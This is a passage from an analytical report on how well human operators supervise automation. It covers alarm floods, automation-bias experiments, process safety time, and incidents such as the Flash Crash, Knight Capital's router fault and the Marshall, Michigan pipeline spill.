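Chemical Processing's *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?* (2021) reports on a later, harder trial, in which 11 operators from a Canadian ethylene plant each dealt with four simulated compressor failures. In every scenario, they had to find an open valve that their screen showed as closed. Two scenarios produced about 250 alarms and the other two about five. Separately, in half of the scenarios a program carried out most of the routine shutdown steps, which cut the operator's actions from about 120 to about eight. The researchers measured perceived workload and how much gas the plant burned off between the first alarm and the discovery of the faulty valve.

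With five alarms instead of 250, the operators found the work much easier, but the plant burned off about as much gas as before. The program reduced both workload and burning. The article concludes that response time, workload and burning fell by 35 to 70 per cent, but this combines the results of the two techniques, which makes alarm reduction appear to have produced a benefit that came from automation. The test may have hidden an advantage of the five-alarm display, because the operators knew in advance that a valve would fail and were already looking for it. They had also used the program for years, while the five-alarm display was new to them. The 250 alarms did amount to a flood, since 250 within even the longest scenario, 45 minutes, is more than 50 every ten minutes.

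On this evidence, fewer alarms make operators' work easier, and neither of the two better simulator studies found that fewer alarms make it worse. Whether fewer alarms also prevent accidents is unproven. Both studies tested capable operators on well-designed or familiar equipment, where there was less to improve than at a refinery that has had a flood of alarms all day.

Filters that use artificial intelligence to decide which alarms to hide should face the same test. Engineers can check a fixed suppression rule before using it by asking whether hiding that alarm in that condition could ever be dangerous. They would have to rely more on trials for a filter that has learned from past data, and the data may contain few serious upsets because they are rare. The flow alarm at Toledo was the most repetitive alarm on the console, so a filter that had learned to hide repetitive alarms might have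 hidden it, along with the best clue to where the naphtha was coming from. A trial that measures only the percentage of alarms hidden can't reveal such a mistake.

### What this means for the three views

The evidence supports relying on trained operators only within measurable limits. Experienced operators handled 20 alarms in ten minutes much better than novices, which supports training, but even they fell behind at 30. Once operators fall behind, the most useful thing they can do may be to stop the process instead of working through the list. CSB thought that shutting down the Toledo unit, or letting it circulate without producing anything, would probably have given people time to find the open valve. An overloaded operator may be too busy to make that decision, so a plant would do better to choose in advance the alarm rate at which it will stop.

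These cases give more support to automatic limits. In the ethylene trial, the reduction in burning came from the automation. After Toledo, the CSB's first recommendation was engineered overflow protection that doesn't rely solely on people. Alarms remain a problem even with such protection, because each automatic shutdown can set off its own flood of them, and someone still has to find out why the shutdown happened.

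Sceptics about sign-off can cite the refinery's own hazard studies, which listed an operator's response to the drum's high-level alarm as a safeguard even though the refinery had no written instructions for that response. In its formal statement of the cause, the CSB names what the operators did at the drum and lists the company's failures as contributing factors, though most of its investigation is about the company.

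Serious accidents are too rare for a study to settle whether rationalisation prevents harm by counting them alone. Suppose a console has a serious release once in 50 years. If companies rationalised 100 consoles, left another 100 alone and waited two years, they could expect four releases in the unchanged group and, if rationalisation halved the risk, two in the other. A difference that small could easily be chance. A study would also need to measure more frequent events, such as how often a process leaves its safe range or an automatic trip has to act. Companies could rationalise their consoles in random order and compare those already done with those still waiting. They could also give both groups of operators unannounced faults on a simulator, including some in which the best clue is an alarm that rationalisation has removed.

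## Whether reliable automation makes its supervisors less careful

Some control systems sound an alarm and also tell the operator what has gone wrong and what to do about it. If that advice is right month after month, checking it starts to look like wasted effort.

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation. In the stirred tank, a diagnostic program might attribute the rising temperature to a stuck cooling valve when the stirrer is broken, and an operator who believed it would send someone to free the valve instead of fixing the stirrer. An omission error is missing a fault that the automation didn't flag. If the program gave no warning, an operator who relied on it might not check the temperature.

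### Why people stop checking

Researchers used to study automation bias and complacency separately. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed both sets of experiments and argued that attention links the two. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. An operator who has to fill in a log, answer a telephone and monitor an automated process will tend to check the process last. Automation bias also saves attention, for example when someone accepts a computer's diagnosis without looking at the gauges.

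Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe a loop through which reduced checking can reinforce itself. Good advice raises trust, trust reduces checking, and the reduced checking does no harm because the advice is good. A failure sets off a loop in the opposite direction, which they expected to be much stronger.

Nobody can watch everything, so an operator who looks at a gauge less often isn't necessarily careless. A researcher needs a standard for how much checking the situation requires before calling an operator complacent. Early studies often lacked one, so the researchers in the experiments below first work out exactly which readings a person would need to see.

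In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues link automation bias to errors people make when automation gives wrong advice, and complacency to errors they make when it fails to give advice. Other researchers call both kinds of error automation bias.

### A spacecraft cabin run by students

The experiments that most resemble control-room work come from a laboratory in Berlin. Participants supervised a simulated life-support system that kept the oxygen, pressure and temperature of a space cabin within set ranges. Now and then a valve leaked or a sensor failed. A computer aid then sounded an alarm and named the fault, and the participant had to order the right repair. Participants also had to record a carbon dioxide reading every minute and click an icon whenever it appeared, so their attention was always divided.

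Each reading stayed hidden until the participant clicked on it, and then showed for ten seconds. This let the researchers see which readings people had opened before accepting a diagnosis, and compare these with the ones they needed. The participants were all engineering students with hours of training, and the researchers told them that the aid could fail and that they should check it.

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) analysed 23 students in two groups. During training, one group saw a diagnostic aid miss two faults out of ten, while the other was only told that this could happen. In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly but did not report the tenth. This fault was missed by 80 per cent of the group that had only been warned, against 18 per cent of those who had seen the aid fail. When the aid missed another fault a little later,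 the two groups did about equally well, because by then everyone had seen it fail.

The aid misdiagnosed the last fault of the test, and 74 per cent of the students followed it, regardless of their training. By then all of them had seen the aid miss two faults. They had learned that it could stay silent during a fault, but they still trusted its diagnoses. In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, students who met wrong diagnoses in training showed the reverse pattern. They checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but didn't watch the system more closely when the aid was silent.

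Manzey and colleagues then ran a larger test of wrong diagnoses, with 88 students. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. After either five or 20 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one.

| What the aid did | Error rate among students who had only heard a warning | Error rate among students who had seen the aid fail in this way |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a fault (Bahner and colleagues) | 80% | 18% |
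| Gave a wrong diagnosis (Manzey and colleagues) | 20% | 5% |

The second row is based on nine errors among 44 students and two among another 44. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 5 per cent figure is imprecise, and the true rate could be above 10 per cent.

The same experiment gives little support to the idea that people become steadily more careless the longer the automation works. Among the students who had never seen a failure, six of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, but only three of 22 did so after 20. This difference is in the opposite direction from the one the theory predicts, and it is small enough to be due to chance. The students' behaviour depended instead on whether they had ever seen the aid fail. As Manzey and colleagues acknowledge, though, a two-hour laboratory session can't show the effect of years of reliable service.

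### People who looked and did not see

Many of the students who accepted a wrong diagnosis had checked it. In the first of their two experiments, Manzey and colleagues gave 42 students one of three versions of the aid. The simplest only named the fault, another also listed the steps to take, and the most automated carried out the steps once the student agreed. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students followed it. Of another 14 students who worked without the aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

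Of the 18 students who followed the wrong advice, 11 had opened every reading needed to detect the error. Students who caught the error spent noticeably longer on each reading than they had before, while those who missed it spent the same time as usual.

The researchers suspected that these students had checked without taking in what they saw. To find out, they stopped the later experiment as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, and asked what the student had just seen. Eleven of the 88 had accepted it, and five of those had opened all the necessary readings. Four of the five couldn't correctly recall what they had looked at. Three said the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if the aid had been right, but it had actually been much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and he couldn't give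 a clear reason.

The numbers are very small, and being asked about a mistake can disturb someone's memory of it. But only four of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis had similar trouble remembering, so the questions weren't especially hard. Manzey and colleagues cite a comparable result with pilots in a simulator, who looked at the display showing which mode the autopilot was in and still got the mode wrong.

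### Pilots, students and accountability

Many of the early studies of automation bias took place in simulated cockpits. *Safety in Avionics* (Aviation Today, 2000) describes one by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, in which 80 student volunteers used a basic flight simulator, half with an automated aid and half with only the flight instruments. The students with the aid responded much less reliably.

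Professional pilots are susceptible too. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) that tested how an automated aid affected pilots' handling of ice on the aircraft. When the aid was right, pilots made more correct decisions than without it. When it was wrong, they did worse than pilots with no aid, even though they could feel from the way the aircraft handled that the advice didn't fit. Wrong information did more harm when the aid recommended an action than when it only showed where the ice was.

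Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, tested whether airline pilots would perform better if they were told they would have to answer for their decisions, and found no significant effect. Pilots who said they already felt accountable did seem to check more and make fewer errors, but the researchers noticed this only when they went back over the data, and careful pilots may be more likely to say that they feel responsible. More experienced pilots were more likely to miss events that the automation hadn't flagged.

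Skitka, Mosier and Burdick got a different result in 2000 with students, who made fewer errors of both kinds when they were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Professional pilots already answer for their decisions at work, so a researcher's instruction may add little. If so, accountability can help people who had none before, but adding more does little for pilots or for traders whose names are already on every order.

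### What people gain from the automation

These findings do not show that people would do better without the aid. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined 18 experiments to see what happens as automation takes over more of a task. According to the summary in Johnson (2025), a paper on industrial systems designed around their workers, people with more automation perform better in routine operation and have a lighter workload, but they are less aware of the situation and recover less well when the automation fails.

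The Berlin experiment fits this only in part. Students using the most automated version settled on the right repair in about 21 seconds on average, compared with 28 for those using the other two, although all three versions gave identical diagnoses. They seem to have agreed faster because the aid did more of the work. For the most complicated faults, they also tended to skip the part of the check that involved adjusting the system and watching what happened. Yet they were no more likely than the others to follow the wrong diagnosis. When the aid was taken away at the end, they were the only aided group that hadn't improved at controlling the oxygen by hand.

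Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to another researcher, doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces at all. They think large technical systems differ in kind from simple ones, so a relationship that holds across 18 experiments might not hold in a refinery. This is a fair objection to generalizing from those experiments, but it doesn't explain away what happened to the pilots in the icing experiment, who were doing a version of their own job.

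The Berlin figures also allow a rough estimate of what the students added. Without an aid, people diagnosed about 91 per cent of the ordinary faults correctly. With the aid, they diagnosed nearly all of them correctly when it was right. The aid was wrong on one fault in 19, and 43 per cent of people followed it then.

| Who makes the diagnosis | Wrong diagnoses per 100 faults |
|---|---|
| A person without the aid | About 9 |
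| The aid without a person | About 5 |
| A person with the aid | About 2 |

So even rather inattentive supervisors removed more than half of the aid's errors. On the same assumptions, the aid would have to be wrong about one time in five before people did better without it. The researchers chose how often the aid failed, and people would probably trust it less if it failed that often, so the calculation can't be applied to any real product. It does show that people can be much worse at spotting a fault when a computer has just misdiagnosed it and still make fewer mistakes overall with the computer than without it.

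An average of this kind can also mislead. The remaining errors are those where the computer was wrong and the person agreed. If the aid tends to fail on unfamiliar and dangerous faults, two of these errors could do more damage than nine ordinary mistakes.

### Advice from newer AI systems

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, brought newer AI into a simulated control room. Their 92 volunteers, in four equal groups, each dealt with three safety-related events in a formaldehyde plant. The system had 80 alarms, which the researchers set up to include nuisance alarms and floods of alarms. Some groups saw alarms coloured by priority, and one saw them all in white. Instructions came on paper, on a screen or from an AI system. The AI combined a Bayesian network, which works out the likely causes of a problem from the evidence, with a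 model trained by reinforcement learning.

The group with coloured alarms and paper instructions rated its instructions slightly higher on average than the other groups did, which suggests that operators won't necessarily prefer the AI. But the ratings only measure what people thought of the support, and the researchers left its effects on performance for later analysis. A volunteer might like an aid because it saves the trouble of checking, so the ratings can't show whether the AI made anyone less careful.

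A closer parallel to the Berlin experiments comes from medicine and involves working professionals. Radiologists at every level of experience read mammograms less accurately when software gives them a wrong suggestion, and less experienced radiologists seem more inclined to follow it.

Advice from a language model may be harder to check than a diagnosis in the space cabin. There, two to four readings were enough to expose most wrong diagnoses, and the contradiction was plain to anyone who took it in, so the Berlin students who failed had an easy check available. A language model may give a trader five reasons why a share is likely to fall, some of them true, and no reading on the screen will prove the conclusion wrong. Even an attentive supervisor may then have little basis for judging the advice.

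### Rejecting good advice

A person who has seen a machine fail can also come to trust it too little. In the experiment with 88 students, trust dropped sharply after a single wrong diagnosis and recovered only after about 20 correct ones. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006), cited by Manzey and colleagues, found that people lose trust in an aid particularly when it fails at something they could easily have done themselves. People may therefore trust an aid less than they should if it is excellent at hard problems but occasionally fails at simple ones.

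Lower trust did no visible harm in the Berlin study. Students who had seen the aid fail early on opened 97 per cent of the readings they needed, against 92 per cent for the others, and this difference lasted for the rest of the session even as their trust recovered. They didn't take significantly longer. Because they could check whether the aid was right, they could doubt it without rejecting it.

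Traders and portfolio managers often have no such check. Suppose a model makes one trade a day and 55 per cent of its trades are profitable, which could be a very good record. If each result is independent of the last, the model will still have, on average, two or three runs of five or more losses in a year of 250 trading days. A manager who switches it off after such a run will abandon a good model for no reason, while believing the decision was prudent. But a manager who has learned to sit through losing runs may also sit through one caused by a change in the market.

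A trading firm can find out whether it was right to overrule a model, unlike the judges in Green's review, whose overrides usually made matters worse. The firm can record each override and what the model would have done, then compare the two results later. It has to count all the overrides, because people will mostly remember and talk about the ones that worked.

### Testing the remedies

Training people with examples of automation failures has the best evidence of any remedy. It worked where a warning didn't, and it didn't make the students noticeably slower. But its effect is narrow, because people learn to look for the kind of failure they have seen, such as the aid missing a fault or giving a wrong diagnosis. An operator's training would have to include every important way the automation can fail, and some of those will be unknown when the training begins.

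A displayed confidence level could tell people when to check most carefully. Suppose an aid makes 1,000 diagnoses, of which 30 are wrong, and marks 50 as uncertain. If 20 of the 30 errors are among those 50, a person who examines only the uncertain diagnoses will find two-thirds of the errors with a twentieth of the work. The other ten errors will be labelled as confident, and people may look at them even less than before. The label is also useless if the aid's confidence is as high when it is wrong as when it is right, so a plant would need to measure this before showing operators the confidence level.

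Explanations may not help people who check a reading without taking in what it shows. The three students who remembered a normal nitrogen flow had apparently seen what the diagnosis led them to expect. An explanation such as "nitrogen flow is normal, which indicates a sensor fault" might have strengthened that expectation. Operators would have something to test if the explanation instead included the reading most likely to prove the diagnosis wrong. ESMA's requirement that trading algorithms be explainable doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of explanation.

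Designers could require people to open the necessary readings before accepting a diagnosis, but this wouldn't reliably prevent mistakes. In the first Berlin experiment, 11 of the 18 students who made a mistake had already opened them. Bainbridge made the same criticism of handwritten logs. A better rule would require people to give their own diagnosis before they see the computer's, which they can't do without reading the gauges. But this would lose much of the time the aid was meant to save, so it probably makes sense only for rare and serious decisions.

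A milder version makes operators wait before the automation acts. In an experiment by Lorenz and others, described by Manzey and colleagues, an aid announced its next action and carried it out after a fixed interval unless the operator objected. Operators with this aid spent more time checking than those with a less automated one, perhaps because they gained nothing by agreeing quickly. The groups also differed in time pressure and practice, so the wait may not explain the extra checking.

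Inserting test faults into ordinary work would repeat the lesson of training. A supervisor might slip a false diagnosis into a simulator session, or send a fake alert to a trading desk through a channel that can't reach the market. The effect of one early failure in Berlin lasted for two hours, which is encouraging but no reason to assume it would last for a year. Tests on a live plant are dangerous because an operator who believes a fault is real may open a real valve. People also learn to recognise tests, so if all the fake alerts arrive on a Tuesday morning, traders will soon learn to be alert mainly at that time.

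Giving the operator control from time to time is another way to prevent complacency. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, which simulates the effect on a computer, treats this as well established by experiments. Taking control also gives operators the practice that Bainbridge thought they needed, and unlike a test fault, it doesn't require deceiving them. This is harder to arrange for a trading algorithm that sends hundreds of orders a second, because no trader can do that work by hand.

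### An operator who agrees with the computer

These findings give some support to keeping a trained person in charge. People supervise automation imperfectly, but they do catch errors, and an inexpensive change in training helped a great deal in the laboratory. However, the findings don't justify assuming that supervisors will be attentive just because it is their job or because they have experience.

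A plant operator who accepts a computer's wrong diagnosis is no longer an independent layer of protection. In Berlin, people misdiagnosed the critical fault 1 time in 14 without an aid and 6 times in 14 when the aid gave them a wrong diagnosis. These findings strengthen the case for automatic limits that use their own sensors and are separate from any program that gives advice.

The computer log of the 11 students supports sceptics of sign-off. It showed that each student had opened every necessary reading before approving the repair, so by normal record-keeping standards they had done their job. In the log, only the time spent on each reading distinguished them from the students who caught the error, and few companies would think to examine that. Sceptics who treat such checks as worthless go too far, though, because more than half of the students given the same wrong diagnosis rejected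 it.

The most useful missing study would follow working operators and traders for months while they used an aid whose errors the researchers could identify afterwards. A randomly chosen half of the staff would train with examples of the aid's failures and meet occasional test faults, while the other half would receive only a warning. The researchers would need to count good advice rejected as well as bad advice followed, because otherwise a training programme that simply made everyone suspicious would look like a success. The study would also need enough wrong diagnoses to detect an improvement. If an aid gave each of 100 operators ten diagnoses a week and one in 200 was wrong, a year would produce about 260 wrong diagnoses. That would be enough to detect a fall in the share operators accepted from 20 per cent to 5 per cent, but not from 20 per cent to 15 per cent.

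## Whether people step in soon enough and to good effect

An operator who rejects a computer's wrong diagnosis still has to find the right one and act on it in time. Engineers break this work into parts to estimate how long it takes. Someone has to detect the problem, diagnose its cause, decide what to do and do it. The equipment then takes time to respond, because an operator can open a cooling valve in seconds while the tank behind it needs minutes to cool. The intervention comes soon enough if

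detection + diagnosis + decision + action + system delay < time until harm.

A louder alarm speeds up detection and a faster valve shortens the delay, but neither helps an operator who has misunderstood the fault.

### How much time a plant allows

Plant engineers call the time until harm the process safety time. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time* defines it as the period between a failure in the process or its controls and the hazardous event that would follow if the safety function didn't act. Some of that period has gone before the alarm sounds. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, start counting at the alarm instead:

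time available = (dangerous reading − alarm setting) ÷ rate of rise.

Engineers use the equipment's design limit as the dangerous reading because nobody knows exactly when a vessel will fail. They then check the answer in a simulation, since readings rarely rise at a steady rate. Even specialists confuse the two periods. In Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* (2025), a member of the committee that writes the relevant international standard said that people often misuse the term and that the committee was adding a new one, "maximum equipment response time".

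Akintoye and Harrow tried their method on the design of a plant that makes para-xylene, an ingredient of plastics. One compressor there normally discharged gas at 62°C, had an alarm at 80°C and could tolerate 120°C. If a fault made the temperature rise by 4 degrees a minute, the operator would have (120 − 80) ÷ 4, or ten, minutes to respond after the alarm. Allowing 20 minutes would require setting the alarm at 40°C. The gas is normally hotter than that, so the alarm would sound constantly, and no workable setting would give the operator enough time to respond to a fault this fast.

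The 2007 edition of EEMUA's alarm guide recommended giving operators at least 20 to 30 minutes to respond to an alarm that counts as a safety layer. Operators in the pipeline simulator experiments took under half a minute per alarm, but they had no other duties. The recommended minimum is longer because it has to allow for an operator who must work out an unfamiliar fault, perhaps after starting with the wrong explanation. Akintoye and Harrow simulated three faults in one part of the para-xylene plant, and all three left operators well under 20 minutes, so none of the alarms could count as a safeguard.

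Automatic trips also have a time limit. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, describes a rule of thumb that a trip should be complete within half the process safety time, and regards this as a judgement about how cautious to be.

### Why nuclear designers ignore operators at first

Designers of nuclear plants must usually assume that operators do nothing useful in the opening minutes of an accident, so automatic systems must keep the reactor safe during that time. Operators may still act, but the safety analysis gives no "credit" for their actions, to use the industry's term. The customary period is about 30 minutes in Germany and Britain, while many older American designs used ten.

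The main reason is that diagnosis takes time and operators are most likely to get it wrong at the start, when alarms are arriving fastest. In 1983 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a handbook by Swain and Guttmann for estimating human error. It gives these chances that a control-room crew will fail to diagnose a single abnormal event:

| Minutes since the first clear sign | Chance that the crew hasn't diagnosed the event |
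|---|---|
| 1 | Certain |
| 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 20 | 1 in 100 |
| 30 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 60 | 1 in 10,000 |

By these figures, operators are a hundred times less likely to miss a diagnosis if the plant can run for 30 minutes without their help instead of ten. However, Swain and Guttmann relied largely on expert judgement, and their figures are much more optimistic than the 1 in 10 chance of failure that chemical engineers assume for an operator's whole response to an alarm.

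Regulators can assume a single round number for operators' response time or calculate it from the task. An American standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8, calculates it, allowing more time for diagnosis when the accident is rarer and more serious and adding time for each control the operators have to work. To have a quicker response accepted, a plant normally has to show that its operators can manage it, often by testing its own crews on a simulator.

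Operators can still do harm early in an incident. At Three Mile Island, the emergency pumps started automatically, and the operators began shutting them down within five minutes.

### Five seconds in the Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour in the Flash Crash. The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, investigated the crash and published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The account below follows the edited summary in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

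At 2:32 p.m., on a day when markets were already falling, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. According to Financial Planning, the trader chose the execution algorithm from a pull-down menu. The algorithm targeted 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took 20 minutes. The company had previously needed more than five hours to sell as many contracts, when it combined manual trading with several algorithms, some of which took account of price and time.

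The algorithm sold faster as trading volume rose, on the assumption that high volume meant the market could absorb more sales. But much of the volume came from high-frequency traders (firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second) passing the same contracts back and forth. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

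The E-Mini fell by about 3 per cent in the four minutes to 2:45, then another 1.7 per cent in 15 seconds. By then buy orders were worth about $58 million, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level. At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's systems automatically paused trading for five seconds. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders but not complete a trade, according to IFM, a financial education body. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise. The fund company's algorithm kept selling until about 2:51, as the price recovered.

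A five-second pause is too short for a person to find out why a market is falling, so most of its benefit probably came from programs resetting themselves and buy orders accumulating. The price might have started rising without the pause, and one event isn't enough to tell. But no person could have decided to pause trading in those last 15 seconds.

Human judgement mattered more after that. Many firms that normally offer to buy and sell shares had programmed their systems to stop after a sharp price move so that traders and risk managers could assess the situation. They asked whether the prices were data errors, how much their firms had lost and whether their systems could handle the volume. They also worried that exchanges would later cancel some trades, which would leave a firm that had bought in one market and sold in another with only one of the two trades. Some feared that there had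 been a catastrophe they hadn't yet heard about.

Some firms offered worse prices or smaller amounts, and a significant number withdrew completely. Others traded by hand, but could follow only some of their usual shares because volume had risen nearly tenfold. Each decision was prudent for the firm, but together they left some shares with no serious buyers. Sell orders then met "stub quotes", token prices that firms post because they are obliged to quote, without expecting anyone to accept. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 level, some at a penny and some at $100,000. The exchanges cancelled these trades after the market closed.

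Traders also helped to end the disorder by checking their data and resuming trading, and most prices had returned to sensible levels by about 3 p.m. The traders needed about 15 minutes, which is quick for a diagnosis but far too slow to prevent the trades at a penny. None of the existing market-wide circuit breakers had been triggered.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, a software fault nearly ruined Knight Capital, which then accounted for about a tenth of all trading in American shares. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes the incident in detail, though Knight neither admitted nor denied this account.

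The fault was in a router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The code Knight was adding for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted completed shares, which was used to determine when Power Peg should stop, without testing whether the function still worked.

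In the days before the launch, a technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. From about 8:01 on the morning of the launch, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff had almost an hour and a half before the market opened at 9:30. But Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, staff didn't generally read them, and nobody acted on them.

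When the market opened, marked orders that reached the eighth server activated Power Peg, which kept sending child orders after it had filled the parent order. In about 45 minutes, the router made more than 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares, while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The SEC (2013) describes the 4 million as orders rather than trades in its announcement of the case. Knight lost more than $460 million. The average was about 1,500 orders and $170,000 a second, although the final loss depended on the prices at which Knight later closed its positions.

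Senior staff at Knight noticed a large position building up in one account as soon as the market opened, so detection wasn't the main difficulty. The account had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, counting purchases and sales together, so at the average rate it would have passed the limit in less than a second. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit, raise an alert or keep up with the volume of trades. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the unwanted ones had come from.

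While the router kept trading, the technology team looked for the cause and tried to fix the fault by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Orders still arrived with the flag, and without the new code they activated Power Peg on those servers too. If Knight's orders were spread evenly across the servers, the removal would have raised the share affected by the fault from one in eight to all of them. Undoing the latest change is often a sensible response to a new fault, but here that change had kept the seven servers safe. The SEC says the removal made the problem worse, but not when the staff did it or how much it added to the loss.

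Knight's staff could have stopped the losses by disconnecting the router, even without understanding Power Peg. They had no procedure for such an incident, and the SEC concluded that they needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Disconnecting after five minutes would have avoided most of the damage, but at the average rate Knight would still have lost about $51 million, which is too much to justify relying on a person alone. In its *Concept Release on Risk Controls and System Safeguards for Automated Trading Environments*, the CFTC argued that firms and regulators in futures markets had to re-evaluate safeguards that relied on human judgement and speed.

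### Seventeen hours at Marshall, Michigan

Enbridge ran its Line 6B oil pipeline from a control centre in Edmonton, Canada. On 25 July 2010, at 5:58 p.m. local time, the line broke in a wetland near Marshall, Michigan. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012) reports that cracks had grown from corrosion beneath the pipe's loose coating until the pipe failed at normal pressure.

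The pipe broke in the last minute of a planned shutdown. Three alarms appeared almost at once, and within about five minutes the leak detection system signalled the largest type of leak. An analyst who interpreted that system's alarms blamed column separation, a gap of vapour in a pipe that isn't completely full of liquid, which staff had often seen during shutdowns. The leak alarm then cleared because the system calculated leaks from the flow of oil, which had stopped. The pressure at Marshall stayed at zero all night, and the outgoing shift didn't tell the next operator about the alarms.

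That operator restarted the line at 4:04 a.m. The leak alarms returned, and pressure beyond Marshall barely rose. A company rule required staff to stop the line if they couldn't resolve such a problem within ten minutes, but the analyst and a shift supervisor told the operator to keep pumping. A supervisor used an unapproved draft procedure to justify a longer attempt. After almost an hour, the operator reported pumping at about 396,000 gallons an hour, but the terminal at the far end had received only 71,000 gallons since the restart. The supervisor had the line shut down.

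During that attempt the operator had told a colleague that either the line had drained or "I'm leaking. One of the two." But the analyst called the leak alarm false, and an on-call supervisor approved another attempt. The operator pumped for another half hour from 7:20 a.m., then told the colleague that it looked like a leak. Later that morning a regional manager accepted the idea of a third attempt. Nobody had telephoned to complain, so he doubted that the pipe had broken.

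Residents had been reporting a strong smell to the local emergency number since the previous evening, but nobody had told Enbridge. At 11:17 a.m. a gas company worker who had seen oil in a creek telephoned the control centre, which closed valves on either side of the break by 11:18. In September an Enbridge executive told Congress that "our response time from our control center can be almost instantaneous", as The Tyee (2012) reported. The valves were closed within about a minute of the call, but diagnosing the break had taken more than 17 hours.

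The line spilled about 843,000 gallons, 81 per cent of it during the two restarts. If staff had left the line shut until someone inspected it, the spill would have been about 160,000 gallons. By the time of the NTSB's report, the cleanup had cost more than $767 million.

The Marshall case is hard to reconcile with the table in the nuclear handbook, in which the chance of a missed diagnosis keeps falling with time. The extra hours gave people more opportunities to repeat the same explanation, column separation, to each other. They could have tested it, because the land was fairly flat, which makes column separation unlikely, and records showed that leak alarms on this line were rare. Experience didn't prevent the mistake either. The operator who later suspected a leak had about three and a half years' experience, while the one on duty when the pipe broke had 29, although he was requalifying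 after six months' leave.

The NTSB criticised how Enbridge's operators worked as a team, though they had the authority to stop the flow without fear of punishment. The analyst's job was to judge whether an alarm was valid, but he also explained it and proposed a remedy, and the people in charge deferred to him.

### What it costs to stop

In all three accidents, people could have stopped earlier, and the losses from doing so look trivial afterwards. But people have to decide whether to accept such losses before they know whether anything is wrong. Suppose a firm buys $100 million of index futures and starts selling $100 million of shares as a hedge. If staff use the kill function after $60 million of sales, $40 million of the futures remains unhedged, and a 2 per cent fall in the market would cost the firm $800,000. Knight was losing that much about every five seconds on average, but staff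 at another firm might incur the loss because of a false alarm.

Stopping a trading system also removes liquidity that other traders rely on. One firm's withdrawal may not matter much, but the SEC and CFTC staff concluded that many withdrawals at once can cause a crisis. So an instruction to switch off whenever in doubt would work badly if every firm followed it at the same time.

Shutting down or restarting a plant has its own risks. At Marshall, the shutdown hid the break because staff expected odd pressures while they were stopping the pumps. The explosion that killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005 happened while staff were restarting a unit.

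Stopping is worth these costs when the chance of a real fault is greater than C ÷ L, where C is the cost of stopping and L is the cost of carrying on with a real fault. Suppose that keeping Line 6B shut for another six hours would have cost $1 million, and that pumping into a broken pipe would have added $500 million to the damage. Staff should have kept the line shut if they thought the chance of a break was more than 1 in 500. An operator who thinks a leak is one of two possible explanations puts the chance far higher than that.

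People rarely decide this way, because the harm from stopping is easier to see than the benefit. Everyone notices a needless stop, and someone has to explain the missed delivery, but nobody sees an accident that a stop prevented. Enbridge had tried to take the decision away from staff with its ten-minute rule, but they had become used to exceeding it. If people can extend a time limit whenever they have an explanation, the limit won't stop them from acting on a wrong one.

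### Skill loss and practice

Intervening also requires skills that people rarely use. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that are normally automated, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. This partly contradicts Bainbridge's fear that process-control skills would fade, and suggests that diagnosis is the bigger worry. However, pilots train regularly, so a plant operator who never takes manual control may lose more skill.

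A 2025 medical study suggests that skills can fade within months. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres began using AI to find growths in other patients. The share of these colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one growth fell from 28 to 22 per cent. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so changes in the patients or workload may explain some of the fall.

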